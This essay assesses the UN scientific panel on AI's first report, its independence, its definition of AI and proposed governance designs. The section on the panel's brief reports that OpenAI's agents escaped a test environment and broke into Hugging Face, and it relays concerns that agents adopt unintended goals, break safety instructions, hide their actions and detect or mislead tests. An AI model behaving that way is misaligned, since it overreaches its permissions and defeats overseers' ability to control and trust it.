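The panel had three months to write its first report. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They ran no tests of their own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the report as a "broad consensus" that no member was expected to endorse on every point, and as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The report was rightly called "preliminary", because the climate panel completes that consultation before it publishes.

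The panel's main warning was that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The length of the software tasks that leading models can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Tests were also becoming less informative, because models may have been trained on the answers, may detect that they are being tested, and can mislead the tester.

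Governments also depend on AI developers for much of what they know. The panel wrote that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Developers set their own risk thresholds too, without standard tests or outside verification.

Much of the report concerned inequality between countries. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimize models for a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides", errors that a safety test in English would miss.

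Two of the panel's findings are especially useful for turning public values into technical requirements. The first concerns human oversight, which almost every government says it wants. The panel found that nobody had yet made oversight measurable, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene, whether an action can be reversed, and who is accountable. It added that placing a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. A parliament that requires only "a human in the loop" may therefore get a reviewer who approves everything the system produces.

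The panel also found that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and that cases where they do so are accumulating. Governments face what it called an evidence dilemma, because by the time they have good evidence of a danger it may be too late to act. The panel cannot resolve this for them, because how much evidence to require depends on whether acting needlessly would be worse than acting too late. Rudner made a similar argument in 1953 about how much evidence scientists need before accepting a hypothesis.

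The panel also acknowledged what it did not know. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect, and the panel drew no overall conclusion about jobs. It said that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons but that the size of the risk was still poorly understood.

It sometimes prescribed policy despite its mandate not to. It wrote that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that banning children from all generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care. Many people would agree with both statements, but the second weighs one group of benefits against one group of harms, and a parliament should make that judgment. The climate panel would have described what a ban would do and left the choice open.

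### What the Geneva meeting could do with it

The panel released the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs called the report a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A small delegation from a country that uses neither language had only the summary to study in the five days before the Dialogue.

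The report's role at the meeting was to give delegates a shared starting point for discussion. The resolution provides for a presentation of the panel's findings, themed debates, and a summary by the meeting's co-chairs. It includes no step for governments to accept or reject findings. Delegates in Geneva could use the report without committing themselves to it, whereas governments at the Glasgow climate summit wrote the climate panel's numbers into their agreement.

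This may change at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. If those understandings include a finding of the panel, governments will have accepted it in a way they have not yet done. By then they will have had time to read the preliminary report, but perhaps not the next one, which the panel plans to publish for the same meeting.

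### A brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The panel's first thematic brief tested whether the panel could respond quickly to an event. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own AI agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents in a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet, but they got out. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July.

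The panel published its brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's confirmation. It released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it in time for the General Assembly in New York. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The brief was unusually well timed and clearly succeeded on salience.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to it: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it has the ability to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, Bengio explained the main argument, that all three had now occurred together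 in a real system.

The immediate lesson the panel drew was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If agents can understand a safeguard and plan around it, adding more of the same kind may not help. The panel also suggested that AI safety was becoming a matter of collective security as well as company management, because a failure in one organization could spread to others and across borders.

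It declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This is the right way to handle a single incident, which can prove that a kind of failure is possible but can't show how often it will happen. The press release was less careful and concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua used a version of that phrase as its headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), and a busy minister is more likely to remember it than the refusal to predict.

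The brief's credibility is harder to judge. Oweke writes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel had no power to demand OpenAI's records. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess how the model behaved. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR's review was to be short and limited to specific questions, without a full investigation of the causes. The panel therefore wrote about causes that no independent investigator had fully established. The EU's AI Office, which can compel a company to answer, sent OpenAI questions only after an October meeting with its scientific panel.

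Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model, and had disregarded the well-tested remedy of holding the company liable. They also asked why the panel had chosen this case for its first brief.

They have a point about emphasis, but the panel did name poor cybersecurity as the default explanation. The disagreement also makes little difference to who was responsible. If all three of Bengio's conditions were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI was responsible for all three. It trained the agents, tested how capable they were and built the environment they escaped from. A court could hold a company liable for bad training just as it could for a badly secured test. But the explanations lead to different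 safety measures. Better containment would be enough if carelessness was the main problem, but not if future agents learn to defeat it.

### Whether the panel has shown that it is independent

The same group of researchers had already criticized the preliminary report a week after it came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that outsiders had no way to check whether anyone had captured the panel, though they said they had no evidence that anyone had. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

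Conflicts of interest are the simplest example. The resolution requires members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and the critics found none in the report. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps such declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The preliminary report names the donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder with roots in the technology industry. It doesn't give the amount or conditions of each donation.

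By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. This is a real drawback, especially for a panel that warns about the power of a few companies. But excluding them would lose expertise, because industry researchers often know more about frontier models than anyone outside. The EU's scientific panel is stricter and requires independence from AI providers. The UN panel could keep its industry members and still bar them from drafting passages about their employers. Readers would need the published declarations to know whether it had done so.

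The UN's replies deal mainly with other kinds of influence. The *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These are useful protections against pressure from officials, but the public cannot learn from them which members own shares in AI companies.

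The panel is closer to the UN than governments had intended. Oweke reports that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN system. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The preliminary report also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and said that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres might help to pay for AI in poorer countries. The members may sincerely hold both views, but a panel that wants to look independent of the UN should explain why it recommends UN projects.

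Tucker and colleagues also wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics. They thought it had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research of some prominent members, and had covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. The report only partly supports this, since at least five of its eight headline findings concern matters such as language, unequal access, disinformation and children's rights. But the panel did not explain how it chose them, so readers cannot tell whether its members judged a topic important or simply knew it best.

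The critics said that the panel had smoothed over its members' differences. The panel reported conflicting research, such as the American and Danish job figures, but did not say which of its own conclusions members disputed, or how many members disputed them. Forty experts from so many fields are unlikely to have agreed about the chance of catastrophe, and a reader would learn more from two or three competing positions than from a consensus that nobody fully endorses. The International AI Safety Report, under the same chair, presents disagreement better.

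The critics' complaint about evidence is weaker. They said that the panel had warned against developers assessing themselves and then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. But the doubling time for software tasks comes from METR, and the science and mathematics scores come from the research group Epoch AI, neither of which sells frontier models. METR does need companies' permission to test unreleased models, so it still depends on developers, and the panel should have explained how it allowed for that. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, overstated how thoroughly the evidence had been checked in a United Nations press release for the launch, which described the report's content as "independently verified". The panel had summarized other people's measurements and verified few, if any, of them itself.

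The panel also cited the International AI Safety Report for some of its most important claims, including the evidence dilemma and the point that assurances of safety depend on developers' goodwill. So governments should not treat agreement between the panel and the report as independent confirmation.

### A definition without people in it

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel for defining AI without reference to the people who build it. Earlier definitions mentioned, or at least implied, those people, but the panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and that modern ones "learn from experience".

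| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system "is designed to operate" with it |
| UN panel, 2026 | Does not mention objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

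Salvaggio argues that this wording draws attention to what the system does and away from whoever made it do so. If a law copied the definition, a company might find it easier to describe a harmful act as something the system had learned than as something its engineers had designed.

Elsewhere in the report, the panel did hold people responsible. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel called "design and deployment decisions" the primary drivers of harm when it discussed how AI systems influence people. The panel also wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The definition therefore did little damage within the report. But lawmakers are more likely to borrow a definition than to read a 58-page document, and restoring the word "designed" would have no downside for the panel.

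### The alternative of a two-thirds vote

The UN could have given governments a formal part in the panel without letting any single one block it. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published from Oxford in April 2025 during the negotiations, sets out such a design. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to government or industry, would write the annual report. The council would aim to approve the report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority could approve it or change its wording. Any government on the council could record its dissent in a footnote.

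| | Climate panel | Oxford proposal | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Scientists whom governments have elected | The council, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can change the main text | Governments by consensus, if the authors agree that the evidence supports it | Two-thirds of the council | Only the panel |
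| What a government that disagrees can do | Block a sentence | Add a footnote | Object in public |
| Time for one report | Five to seven years | One year | One year; three months for the first |

Morse and colleagues argued that governments would take a report more seriously if they had approved it, and that a majority vote would be fast enough for AI. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 governments approves updates to safety standards. They also wanted one of the expert groups to suggest thresholds for judging AI risk, which a council of governments could then have debated. The present panel has no formal way to arrange such a debate.

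The two-thirds voting rule has drawbacks. If all 40 governments voted, 27 could rewrite a finding and 14 could block the whole report. The bloc that Oweke represented makes up about 69% of the UN's members. On a council with the same proportions, it would hold about 28 seats, enough to change any sentence if its members voted together. Morse and colleagues wanted seats for each region and for the leading AI countries, which would change these numbers, and a bloc that large would rarely vote together. Still, the possibility gives richer countries an obvious reason to prefer a panel whose reports no government can edit.

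A more serious weakness is that the experts, unlike the climate panel's authors, would have no veto, so a large enough majority of governments could overrule them on a question of fact. The expert groups' own reports would come out separately, so readers could compare them with the result, but few ministers would do so.

The UN's design protects the findings better but is less likely to get governments to accept them. Protecting the findings probably matters more, because the subject changes within months and a report that spends a year in negotiation would be out of date. The panel could still borrow from the Oxford plan by inviting governments to comment in writing on a draft, publishing its answers, and printing footnotes from any government or panel member who still disagreed. This would meet much of the critics' demand for visible disagreement without letting governments change the text.

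Governments still control whether the panel survives. The panel depends on voluntary donations and whatever support the UN can find within its existing budget. At a review planned for 2027, the General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The next annual report is due that May, so the panel's members will be writing it for the governments that are about to decide the panel's future.
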